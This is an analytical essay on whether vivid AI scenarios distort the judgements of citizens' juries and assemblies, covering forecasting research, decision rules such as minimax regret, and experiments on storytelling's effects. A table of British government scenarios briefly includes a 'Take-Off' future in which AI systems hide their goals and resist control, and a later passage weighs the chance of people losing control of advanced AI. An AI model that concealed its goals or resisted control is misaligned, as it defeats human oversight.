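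The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts can overestimate probabilities after working through scenarios. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his book on the accuracy of political forecasts, describes exercises in which experts considered possible futures for Japan and Canada, including whether Quebec would break away from Canada. After exploring how events could unfold, the experts gave the rival futures probabilities that added up to more than one.

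Tetlock divided forecasters into "hedgehogs", who see the world through one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes generally forecast better. Collins reports in *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's book, that when events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59 per cent of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19 per cent. But imagining scenarios distorted foxes' judgement more, because they were readier to see how each scenario might come true and so raised their estimates for too many of them at once. Facilitators of mini-publics encourage people to think like foxes, so they may make participants prone to the same error.

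Asking people to compare the possibilities more systematically may not help. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports an experiment on analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique in which analysts check each piece of evidence against several rival explanations. The technique did not improve accuracy, and analysts showed unpacking effects whether or not they used it. But the average error fell by 61 per cent when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly and then combined the analysts' answers. The staff of a citizens' assembly could do the same with its members' forecasts if they collected the forecasts as numbers and kept them separate from the recommendations.

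### How "if" turns into "when"

The experiments describe errors that individuals make within minutes. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought a whole academic field, the ethics of nanotechnology, was making a similar error over several years. Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, and writers on its ethics were debating immortality and mind reading. Nordmann (2007) argued in *If and Then* that such writers begin with a conditional and then treat it as though it were already established.

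Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, uses one of Nordmann's examples to show, step by step, how an imagined future can distort judgement. A writer supposes that a direct interface between brains and machines becomes possible, then says that machines will be used to read minds and that this threatens people's privacy. The reader ends up worrying about how to protect private thoughts, though nobody has asked whether the interface is likely or whether it could read thoughts at all. In Nordmann's words, "an imagined future overwhelms the present". In another of his examples, about AI, the argument is that if machines come to act more and more independently, criminal law must change to hold them responsible.

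Nordmann also showed how a very large "if" can rest on little evidence. Paralysed patients with brain implants had learned to spell words on a screen, at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute about four years later. The draft minutes of a workshop on the subject suggested that, if progress continued at a similar rate, the patients might communicate at close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. He contrasted this with the debate on global warming, in which nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water, and the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it.

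For mini-publics, the most important objection to vivid futures is that they take up scarce moral attention. Nordmann and the technology scholar Arie Rip later put this in terms of opportunity costs. In *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), they observed that ethicists were fascinated by implants that might one day read thoughts but mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which was already helping patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter people's moods and even their personalities. They added that social scientists can create the same confusion when they present "dramatic visions of the future" to members of the public to get interesting responses.

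A citizens' jury that meets for four days has perhaps 25 hours of discussion. If it spends ten of them on AI in 2045, it has ten fewer for the software that already screens job applicants and benefit claims. Critics often argue more broadly that AI catastrophe stories crowd out concern about present harms.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the focus on whether scenarios are speculative is a distraction. She argued that if ethicists considered only what was likely or current, science would advance without moral guidance, and some of the most important work in ethics would become impossible. In her view, attention should depend on how much is at stake, so an unlikely outcome can deserve preparation if it is bad enough. For instance, a 2 per cent chance of harm to a million people means 20,000 people harmed on average, which is more than a certain harm to 10,000.

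Roache's argument is a good answer to anyone who wants to exclude unlikely futures altogether. But the calculation depends on the 2 per cent estimate, and imagined scenarios tend to inflate such estimates. If a vivid story raised it to 6 per cent, the danger would seem to deserve three times as much attention. So the argument works best when the people who set priorities don't get their probabilities from the story.

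Nordmann's rule of admitting only credible futures also has a problem, because it depends on somebody's sense of what is credible, which can be as unreliable as a storyteller's imagination. One of his cases was a 2006 passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that nobody could safely assume human-level AI was impossible or thousands of years away, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann objected that being unable to rule something out is not a reason to take it seriously. His logic was right, but AI has advanced so far since then that a jury that had spent its time on Bostrom's question in 2007 would now look well prepared.

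Armin Grunwald, a German specialist in technology assessment, took a middle position in 2010 and developed it in later work. He accepts speculation about future technology if those who speculate make clear what kind of knowledge each part rests on and do not present the result as applied ethics, the branch of ethics that helps people decide what to do. He calls such speculation "explorative philosophy". A mini-public that followed this rule might use a scenario set in 2045 to find out how its members think about dependence or dignity, but it would not draft regulations based on that scenario.

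Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, looked mainly at computing and defended speculation because it brings out important values that might otherwise be ignored. Urueña thinks Nordmann's criticism applies mostly to people who treat scenarios as predictions. It applies much less to those who use several futures to explore possibilities, or who examine a scenario critically by asking who promotes it and what it takes for granted.

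Nordmann conceded from the start that there is nothing wrong with public debate in which visions of the future help a society reflect on itself. He noted that philosophers have always used improbable cases to discover values, and that readers of fiction can explore who they might want to be because they needn't decide whether the story is true. He objected to presenting the same story as foresight. An AI scenario for a mini-public has to work partly as fiction and partly as foresight. The organisers want members to suspend disbelief while they discuss it, but they also invited the members because the technology may be coming.

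### Vividness alone is a weak persuader

A film about the future may not distort people's judgement more than a dull briefing on the same subject, though the evidence against imagined futures seems to imply that it must. In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments on whether concrete, colourful information sways people more than a pallid version of the same content, as psychologists had expected. There was some evidence that people remember vivid information better, but in most experiments it did not persuade them more. The main exception was that the story of a single case often outweighed statistics, and Taylor and Thompson doubted that vividness was the reason.

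Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, likewise concluded that vividness often has no effect on attitudes, and that when it does, it can make them either more or less favourable. They argued that vivid material makes people think more about a message, so the effect depends on whether the thoughts that come to mind are favourable. On this account, a moving film made to promote AI nurses could put a jury off them.

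These results are consistent with the earlier ones because the experiments changed different things. Research on vividness keeps the content the same and changes how it looks or sounds. Carroll's students did the imagining themselves, and Tversky and Kahneman added new events to the prediction. So a film's quality probably distorts judgement less than the causal chain it presents and the effort the audience puts into imagining it. A plainly typed scenario with five linked steps may distort forecasts more than a beautiful picture of a hospital, and a role-play may distort them more than either. Nobody seems to have compared all three on the same AI scenario.

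Scenario planners also defend their method by arguing that people start out far too sure of themselves. Someone who has pictured only one future for AI will give it too much weight, and a contrasting story can reduce that confidence. Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher who also worked on scenario planning, argued in 1993 that the method counters one bias with another. Detail makes an unfamiliar future seem too likely, which can offset people's attachment to the future they expect. In his experiments, business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. This is an improvement for people whose ranges were too narrow, but the effect can go too far, as it did with Tetlock's foxes, who were less overconfident to begin with.

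Accuracy is a more demanding test than width. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared forecasters trained to counter biases with a control group over four years, in a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. The training took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent, measured by Brier scores, which penalise forecasters according to how far their probabilities were from what happened.

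The tournaments also included a course in scenario development. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that it taught people to question their assumptions, identify what drives events, and consider best and worst cases. It also taught them that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100 per cent, so even a gain from this course would not show that contrasting stories help by themselves. The tournaments are better evidence that ordinary forecasters can quickly learn to resist some of these errors. Even a short citizens' jury has time for an hour of training, but the tournament questions were answered soon enough to score, unlike questions about AI in 2045.

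### Distorted forecasts and distorted values

Most of this research measures what people expect to happen and provides little direct evidence of what they care about. That difference matters for the jury that rejected AI in intensive care. One juror wanted a human to answer for life-and-death decisions, and her reason is as good as before even if the story made her overestimate how soon such machines will arrive. But if the story made another juror expect mistakes, its writer partly determined his vote.

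Organisers can therefore protect many judgements by asking conditional questions. Jurors asked "If the system made fewer mistakes than doctors, would you accept it?" don't have to predict how accurate it will be. Votes on priorities are harder to protect this way. To decide whether a government should spend money on problems with AI tutors or on preventing rogue AI, people have to consider both how bad each problem would be and how likely it is, so a distorted forecast distorts their answer.

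A distorted value is also much harder to define than a distorted probability estimate. Probabilities have to add up, and they can eventually be checked against events. A juror who cares more about explanations after hearing about the daughter at the hospital hasn't broken any comparable rule. The cable television experiment comes closest to addressing this problem, because it measured what people chose to buy. But we can't tell from the subscriptions whether imagining cable made homeowners want it more or only made them expect to use it.

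An experiment could test whether a vivid scenario changes how likely people think a harm is or how much weight they give it. Every participant would be given the same probability of an AI accident, say 5 per cent, but some would read a vivid account of the accident and others a plain one. They would then say how much convenience or money they would give up to prevent it. If those who read the vivid account would give up more, while still putting the chance at 5 per cent, the account has changed how much weight they give the harm. Critics of vivid scenarios would call that a distortion, while defenders would say that the people who read the plain account had not yet understood what the accident would be like.

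## The case for using scenarios within limits

People with a middle view accept much of what both sides say. They want organisers to use stories about future AI for tasks where a distorted forecast does little harm, and to show a mini-public several futures instead of one.

### Which tasks suit a mini-public

In *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (August 2026), the blogger Xiyue divides AI governance into four tasks: stating what society values and how much risk it will bear, diagnosing technical incidents, choosing a response in an emergency, and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Xiyue would give citizens' assemblies the first and last tasks.

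Stating values requires judgement about a society's purposes, and an assembly can do it slowly. Xiyue gives the example of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose members turned a long-term emissions target into policy proposals while discussing social justice and acceptable burdens. The review suits assemblies for a similar reason, as it compares what officials did with norms that the public accepts.

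Assemblies are less suited to diagnosing failures. If an AI system that dispatches ambulances starts sending them to the wrong addresses, engineers have to find the fault within hours. An assembly works over weeks or months and usually lacks the specialised knowledge. Telling its members exactly how the system failed might also help someone make it fail again.

An emergency response needs both speed and democratic authority. Xiyue proposes that an assembly meet beforehand to set limits on what officials may do. In the ambulance case, the assembly might let officials switch the system off at once but require a parliamentary vote to keep it off for more than a month. It might also forbid officials from giving patients' records to the manufacturer. Officials could then act quickly, and a later review could check their conduct against these limits.

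Xiyue argues from the nature of the tasks and doesn't compare assemblies that have attempted them. The essay doesn't discuss scenarios either, but its division of tasks suggests where they belong. Engineers diagnosing a fault need the system's logs, and reviewers need a record of what officials did, so an imagined future would only get in their way. People setting emergency bounds can hardly work without a scenario, since the emergency hasn't happened. Even an improbable scenario can be useful to them, for example by revealing that nobody has the authority to switch the system off.

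### Acceptable risk depends on the odds

Values and facts are harder to separate than this division implies. Someone might accept a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal dispatching error but refuse a one-in-a-hundred chance, so it makes little sense to ask whether the risk is acceptable without saying how large it is. Even the French convention mixed the two, because whether a policy proposal would cut emissions is a question of fact.

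Values also enter into technical diagnosis. Engineers who suspect a fault have to decide how sure they must be before they shut the system down. Let *p* be the chance that the fault is real, *L* the harm of leaving a faulty system running, and *C* the harm of shutting down a sound one. Shutting down is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

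If a jury judges that running a faulty system is nine times as bad as a needless shutdown, the engineers should shut the system down once they think the chance of a fault is above 10 per cent. If the jury judges it 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. The jury only has to compare the harms and can leave the engineers to estimate the chance of a fault.

This largely rescues the division, but the jurors still need to know roughly what each harm would involve, and a moving story about one patient could affect the ratio they choose. The method also needs experts who broadly agree on *p*. Engineers can estimate *p* for an ambulance system from past faults, but for the chance that people lose control of an advanced AI system, some experts might say 1 per cent and others 30. With a threshold of 10 per cent, whoever chose the experts would in effect make the decision.

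### Building a set of contrasting futures

If a single story can push people's forecasts in one direction, an obvious remedy is to show them futures that differ in important ways. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how to build such a set. In 2023 the office and its experts identified five highly uncertain factors that would matter greatly to the future of AI. They gave each factor two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They then checked every outcome against every other and threw out combinations that were inconsistent. A future in which feeble AI causes mass unemployment, for example, might be inconsistent. Thirteen combinations remained, and the experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

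The 2026 version has six factors, each on a scale from 1 to 5: how capable AI becomes, how widely companies and countries share access to the best systems, security, adoption, job displacement and global cooperation. The office wrote five new stories from these factors.

| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | Some of the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of mental tasks | Little economic gain, and few job losses outside certain roles |
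| Open Frontier | Better than people at a minority of mental tasks | Many countries compete, and criminals misuse AI widely |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most mental tasks | An economic boom, with people still involved in most work |
| Transformation Economy | Equal to most people at most mental tasks | Widespread job losses, with most profits going overseas |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all mental tasks | An arms race, and AI systems that hide their goals and resist control |

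The ends of each scale are relative, so even a score of 1 for capability means AI substantially more capable than that of 2026, and the set contains no future in which progress stops. The office also left out any new action by the British government so that civil servants could test their own policies against each story. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* uses a simpler method, building five scenarios from two variables, the speed of progress and how concentrated development is.

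A set of several scenarios can still be unbalanced. The earlier British set also had five, but the Government Office for Science deliberately left out any that were largely benign, according to its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). It then commissioned two workshops in which 32 members of the public discussed all five. Participants preferred a future called "AI Disappoints", in which the technology falls short of expectations, and one explained that "the others were more gloomy". They also put safety ahead of capability and found risks easier to imagine than opportunities.

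The facilitators told participants why the futures were so bleak. Participants had also voiced more concern than excitement before seeing any of the scenarios, so the scenarios didn't create all of their caution. But the preference for "AI Disappoints" is hard to interpret, because nobody could choose a future in which AI went well. The office added the "Augmented Growth" scenario in 2026 to give a more balanced picture. If it had been on the list three years earlier, "AI Disappoints" might have come second.

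### Looking for actions that suit every future

Once organisers have several scenarios, they can ask which actions would be worth taking in all of them. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and the Windfall Trust, which works on AI's economic effects, tried this in Washington on 29 and 30 July 2026. They brought together 46 leaders from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations, according to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*.

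The participants considered two versions of 2030, based partly on the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. In "Slow", AI progress slows, and underemployment and unstable incomes spread without showing up in the main unemployment figures. In "Fast", jobs disappear more quickly than new ones appear, and the owners of assets take most of the gains. Small groups worked backward from both futures to what people should start doing in 2026. They began with a list of draft recommendations, changed and added to it, and then voted.

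In the discussions about the United States, the proposals with more support included taxes on wealth generated by AI, wider collective bargaining, more generous unemployment insurance and a large expansion of training. In the discussions about the rest of the world, such proposals included open AI models trained on local data and worker protections in government purchasing. American participants generally wanted training in both futures, but participants in the global discussions tended to see it as most relevant to "Slow" and preferred public investment and social protection for "Fast".

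The workshop shows that the method can produce specific proposals, and that comparing futures can reveal which proposals depend on a forecast. It doesn't show what the public values, because about a third of the participants had ties to industry and most of the others worked for unions or civil society groups. A random sample of the public might well have supported different taxes or put training last.

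Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* had presented scenarios as an alternative to "an abstract debate about probabilities", but the participants still argued about how likely each future was.

### Choosing without probabilities

In principle they could have avoided that argument. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a way to do so in 1951, as Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain. For every future, you ask how much better you could have done if you had known it was coming. The shortfall is the regret. If *w*(*c*, *s*) is the score of policy *c* in future *s*, its regret in that future is

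*R*(*c*, *s*) = (the highest score that any available policy gets in *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*)

You then choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, a rule called minimax regret.

Suppose an education ministry is deciding what to do about AI tutors and considers three futures. In Stall, the tutors hardly improve. In Steady, they become good, but pupils still need teachers. In Surge, they teach almost everything better than people can. The ministry could replace many teachers under a ten-year contract, try the tutors alongside teachers on yearly contracts, or wait. The table gives each policy an invented score out of 100 for how well it serves pupils in each future, with its regret in brackets.

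| Policy | Stall | Steady | Surge | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 20 (40) | 60 (10) | 90 (0) | 40 |
| Try | 50 (10) | 70 (0) | 60 (30) | 30 |
| Wait | 60 (0) | 40 (30) | 20 (70) | 70 |

In Stall, waiting is the best policy, with a score of 60. Replacing teachers scores 20, so its regret is 60 − 20 = 40. Across the futures, trying the tutors has a maximum regret of 30, the lowest of any policy, and the ministry can choose it without estimating how likely each future is.

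But the ministry still had to choose which futures to consider. If it removes Stall because nobody there believes that progress will slow, the largest regret from replacing teachers falls to 10, while the largest regret from trying the tutors is still 30. The rule now selects replacing teachers, although none of the remaining scores has changed. Dominitz and Manski warn that the chosen action can vary markedly with the set of possible futures, and that abstract decision theory gives no guidance on which futures to include.

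Organisations do remove futures in this way. When the British health department adapted *AI Scenarios 2030*, it assumed AI would be highly capable and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, according to the Government Office for Science. That assumption is a forecast, perhaps a sensible one after several years of rapid progress, but a health plan that works in all three futures could fail if progress slows. The Washington workshop also left out a possibility. Workers do badly in both "Slow" and "Fast", so participants couldn't check whether their proposals would still be a good idea if AI raised most people's wages.

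A mini-public could help set the scores. Waiting scores well in Stall only if people care about what teachers give children besides exam results, which is for the public to judge. But each score also depends on a prediction of what the policy would do in that future, so jurors would need experts to describe the consequences before they rated them.

### Whether a balanced set makes every future look equally likely

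Critics of balanced sets say that if organisers give five futures the same space and leave out the odds, people will assume the odds are equal. Some organisations come close to encouraging that assumption. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) quotes the British electricity company National Grid, which gave its scenarios no probabilities but added, "We like to believe each scenario is equally plausible". The paper points out that this arguably endorses treating no scenario as more likely than another.

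Psychologists have found that people's probability estimates depend partly on how the possibilities are divided. If you ask people how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, they tend to think of two possibilities and start from one half. If you ask how likely it is that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, they tend to think of seven and start from one seventh. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* reports that people's estimates are biased towards these starting points. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* found the same bias towards equal probabilities in a method that professional analysts use to collect estimates. In 2025 Ding and Feldman repeated several of the original studies with 603 Americans. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) reports that most of the effects reappeared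 but were smaller. None of these studies was about AI scenarios in a deliberating group.

If jurors reacted to the British scenarios in the same way, they would lean towards a 20 per cent chance of Take-Off, because it is one of five stories, and a 40 per cent chance that AI progress slows, because two of the stories begin that way. The Government Office for Science gave no likelihoods. It also said that the real future would mix elements of several stories, so the five don't have separate probabilities that should add up to one.

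Experience with climate scenarios suggests that people make their own assumptions about likelihood when they aren't given probabilities. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) notes that, without probabilities, people may see the highest-emissions pathway as the most likely future, as an extreme one, or as something in between. Researchers also improvise, and *Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios* (2026) observes that they mostly pick the scenarios that interest them or treat all scenarios equally.

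Defenders can reply that minimax regret doesn't assume equal odds, because it doesn't use odds. A ministry that gave Surge a 50 per cent chance and the other two futures 25 per cent each would expect an average score of 65 from replacing teachers and 60 from trying the tutors. Under minimax regret, it would still try the tutors. That is reassuring if nobody trusts the percentages, but if they are good, the rule ignores useful information, and a far-fetched future can count for as much as a probable one.

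Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, suggest a compromise. They give each future a weight between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs on the list, and multiply the regrets in that future by its weight. Unlike probabilities, the weights don't have to add up to one, so the ministry can lower one without raising another. If it gives Stall a weight of 0.5 and leaves the others at 1, the regret from replacing teachers in Stall drops from 40 to 20, and replacing them becomes the best choice, as it does at any weight below 0.75. The paper also allows for a future that is "none of the above", and proposes limits on how well or badly each policy could turn out in it.

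Choosing the weights is subjective, as they acknowledge, so people who disagree about the odds will probably disagree about the weights too, but they will have to do so openly. For a citizens' jury, a simpler method could be enough. Its organisers could explain that giving scenarios equal space doesn't mean they are equally likely, show how widely experts' estimates vary, and check whether the jury's recommendation would change anywhere within that range.

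### Whether robust policies are bland

A policy that people could support in every imagined future may be too vague to be useful. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) gives businesses a list of "no-regret" strategies for AI, including "Start small, build fast, scale what works" and aligning their technology and talent strategies. Companies are unlikely to reject such general advice, and it is hard to tell whether they have followed it.

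The British list of 2025 was more substantial. It recommended tackling bias in AI, teaching people to use AI safely and working more closely with other countries. But the Government Office for Science left the contested questions, such as whether companies should release powerful models openly, for a separate discussion of trade-offs. The Washington proposals were even more specific, yet many participants worried that these proposals might not be enough to deal with the disruption in "Fast".

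The term "no-regret" is also too strong. In Savage's sense, a no-regret policy would be the best policy in every future, which would leave little to deliberate about. None of the three tutor policies comes close to meeting that standard.

A robust choice can be cautious or drastic, depending on which mistake would do more harm. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) took 100 model structures from published climate research, derived candidate policies from them, and ranked the policies by their largest regret across a range of futures. Allowing for the possibility that any one model was wrong favoured faster emissions cuts. Similarly, in the tutor example, if trying the tutors scored only 20 in Surge, its regret there would be 70, and replacing teachers would be the robust choice.

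Policies can also change as events unfold. The ministry could begin with yearly contracts and agree to expand them once the tutors pass a set test. Some groups in Washington proposed similar triggers that would automatically start responses such as expanded unemployment insurance. Others objected that governments have historically created such policies only after a crisis forced them to. If they are right, a trigger will do little good unless the government commits to it beforehand, much as Xiyue wants it to do with emergency powers. A citizens' jury would be well placed to choose the trigger, because how much unemployment should bring extra help depends on what people owe one another. Official statisticians can then report when unemployment reaches that level.

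## What vivid scenarios change in controlled experiments

A story about the future can lead people to consider more things, make a distant risk feel personally close, or change the policies they support. These effects don't always occur together. A juror who reads about a patient being refused an intensive-care bed without explanation might notice a harm she had overlooked but not worry much about it, or she might worry a great deal and still vote as she would have before. In randomised experiments, vivid stories have changed what people think about and how close a risk feels more reliably than they have changed which policies people support.

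None of these experiments had participants discuss a scenario with each other, and only some of the scenarios were about AI.

### Widening what people consider

In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people, most with technical backgrounds, to describe at least two good and two bad uses of a healthcare AI system, such as one that listened round the clock to older people with dementia. Fifteen participants started straight away. Another fifteen first read two short stories, one in which the system helped somebody and one in which it did harm. The remaining fifteen discussed similar stories with AI characters playing a moderator and experts such as a nurse or an engineer.

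The researchers sorted the harms that people named into 17 categories and measured how widely the answers were spread, using a quantity called Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of answers in category *i*. If everyone names the same kind of harm, *H* is 0. If the answers split evenly between four categories, each category contributes ¼ × 2 = ½, and *H* is 2. Entropy is easier to picture when converted to an effective number of categories, 2 to the power *H*, which is the number of equally common categories that would give the same entropy. In the four-category example, that is 2² = 4.

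| Group | Harms named | Categories used, out of 17 | Entropy | Effective number of categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No story | 62 | 7 | 2.329 | 5.0 |
| Stories only | 69 | 10 | 2.927 | 7.6 |
| Stories and discussion | 68 | 17 | 3.701 | 13.0 |

The stories made little difference to how many harms people named, but they made the harms much more varied. Damage to health or well-being, loss of a service, and violations of privacy made up 79 per cent of the harms named without a story, compared with 43 per cent in the discussion group. People in that group also mentioned harms that nobody else did, such as damage to cultural practices and the use of technology for violence. The benefits people named became more varied too, with the effective number of categories rising from 5.3 without a story to 9.5 with stories and 14.6 with discussion.

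This is encouraging for anyone who wants a jury to think broadly about AI, but each group had only fifteen people. Zhao and colleagues report that all the differences in entropy are statistically significant, with t statistics in the hundreds, which is implausibly high for groups this small. They appear to have treated resampled copies of the same answers as new data, which would make the result look far more certain than it is. The two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both story groups also saw five extra slides about using stories to think through harms and benefits, so the stories alone may not explain the differences.

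It is also unclear how much participants imagined for themselves. One said the story had drawn attention to "masking of feelings". The stories were based on simulated scenes, and the paper's example includes software that flags a patient for possible emotional masking. If the participant had read a story like that, she was remembering a harm that somebody else had thought of. To find out, researchers could count only the harms that appeared in neither the stories nor the AI characters' remarks. A jury benefits from hearing about a real danger wherever the idea came from, but an organiser shouldn't report that the public came up with a danger that the materials supplied.

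### Making a risk feel close

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a policy risk feels closer to people who write a story about it happening to them. Each participant fills in a form about their life. A language model uses the answers to write an opening, predict how the event would affect them, and work out a plot. The participant then continues the story, and the system suggests the next few words whenever they pause. Participants accepted about one in six suggestions. They supplied most of the feelings, and the system supplied more of the physical detail.

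The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding, and the second, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts everyday life. In each experiment, about a third of the participants spent six or seven minutes writing a story about the risk. In the first, they wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for training such doctors. Another third read a story that experts had written on the same general subject. The rest used the system to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours.

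The table shows how far the people who wrote about the risk differed from each comparison group, in standard deviations (SDs).

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | Expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

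If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.54 SDs means a typical person who wrote about the satellite attack supported satellite security more strongly than about 71 per cent of those who read the expert story. For science funding, the effect was 0.16 SDs and the equivalent figure is only about 56 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

The study design partly explains the large effects on closeness. One question asked how clearly people could imagine cuts to science funding affecting them personally, and participants who wrote about those cuts had just spent six minutes imagining this. People who had written about a celebrity would be expected to score lower. The comparison with the expert stories is a stricter test, but the expert story in the science experiment was about a girl who recovered from cancer after a new treatment, with no prompt for readers to consider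 how a funding cut would affect them.

Subtracting one comparison from the other gives a rough estimate of the effect of the expert stories alone. Relative to unrelated writing, they raised closeness by about 0.44 SDs for science funding and 0.52 SDs for satellites, and changed policy attitudes by about −0.06 and 0.13 SDs respectively. Mini-publics usually receive finished scenarios, so these smaller figures are probably a better guide than the headline results to the effect of a briefing story.

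Ashkinaze and colleagues think attitudes moved more on satellites than on science funding because people had not yet made up their minds about satellites. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. In the comparison groups, political ideology explained 3.9 per cent of the variation in attitudes to science funding but only 0.7 per cent for satellites. In the science experiment, writing the story moved attitudes by 0.32 SDs relative to the expert story among people who said they knew little about science funding, but had almost no effect among the others. In the satellite experiment, participants who were less familiar with the topic also moved more, but the difference was clear only in the comparison with unrelated writing.

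This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also measured attitudes differently. The science experiment had only two questions. One asked how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade, which a story about future cuts is unlikely to change. The other asked what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health, a figure that few people could judge. The satellite experiment had seven questions, including whether participants would vote against a candidate who had cut funding for satellite security. The researchers changed the questions because they couldn't tell whether the story in the first experiment had little effect or had changed something they weren't measuring. Part of the gap between 0.16 and 0.54 may therefore come from better questions.

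It is hard to say which of the two subjects advanced AI resembles. As with science funding, most people have heard a lot about AI and many have strong feelings about it. But few have a settled view on whether developers should need a licence to train a large model, or who should be able to switch one off. If unfamiliarity makes attitudes easier to change, a vivid scenario might not change a juror's general opinion of AI but still have a large effect on her vote about a specific rule.

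### Letters that raised empathy but not support

A personal story did much less in an experiment on climate change. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) showed American parents two versions of 2050, one where the public had supported climate policies and one where it had rejected them. Some parents read a factual report. Others read the same content as an AI-written letter, either from a stranger living in 2050 or from their own child, whose name, age and location they had given beforehand.

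Compared with the report, the stranger's letter raised parents' empathy with people living in 2050 by 0.63 points, and the letter from their own child raised it no further, by 0.54. Neither letter had a detectable effect on support for a package of climate policies. On a seven-point scale, the estimated changes were −0.01 and −0.05 points, and the margins of error allowed for an increase of at most about 0.2. Participants who read a letter were 3 or 4 percentage points more likely to give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, but that difference could be due to chance.

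The letters even made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. Estimates for the bad future hardly changed. This conflicts with the idea that picturing an event makes it seem more likely, as Carroll found when students imagined an election victory. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that seeing contrasting outcomes in one message may have made the happy one look less achievable. But the factual report set out both futures too, so the contrast can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a cheerful letter from 2050 contains more details to doubt. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

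Another weakness of the study is that the analysis covers only the 1,654 parents who read both futures, out of 2,422 who passed the quality checks. Of these, 659 had the report, 515 the stranger's letter and 480 the child's letter. If the groups began at about the same size, roughly four in five people finished the report, against three in five for the child's letter. The researchers had announced this rule beforehand, but it means the final groups were no longer fully random. Parents who finished a long letter about climate change were probably unusually interested in the subject, which makes the lack of any effect on their policy views more striking.

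Several things could explain why the satellite stories changed attitudes and the letters didn't. Americans have argued about climate policy for decades, so the parents probably already had firmer opinions. The letters also didn't make climate change feel less distant or the future more vivid. They made parents feel for people in 2050, while the satellite stories made participants think about their own commutes and bank cards. Agreeing with the parents' policy package also meant accepting heavy taxes on coal and oil, whereas the satellite questions involved no comparable burden.

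The comparison groups also differed, which matters most for a citizens' jury. The parents in every group received the same two futures, so the experiment tested what a letter adds to a factual account. The As-If Machine combined new information, a personal plot and the work of writing, and its comparison groups read or wrote something else. Jury organisers will normally be choosing between a story and a plain briefing on the same subject, so the climate experiment is more relevant to them. It suggests that a story will make jurors more sympathetic without changing their votes, but a single experiment on a subject as contested as climate change can't settle the matter for AI.

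### Stories about AI catastrophe

Vivid stories about AI can make people more worried. In an online experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes or a harmful chatbot. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that used statistics to show the scale of the problem. Both versions increased concern, but the stories about a victim increased it more, and readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story, about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, was the only one that described a hypothetical future instead of a reported event.

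This result fits the exception Taylor and Thompson found in their review, that single cases influence people more than statistics do. It also casts some doubt on the assumption that people need a real example before they will take an AI risk seriously. However, the measured outcome was concern, and as the climate letters showed, feelings can change while policy views stay the same.

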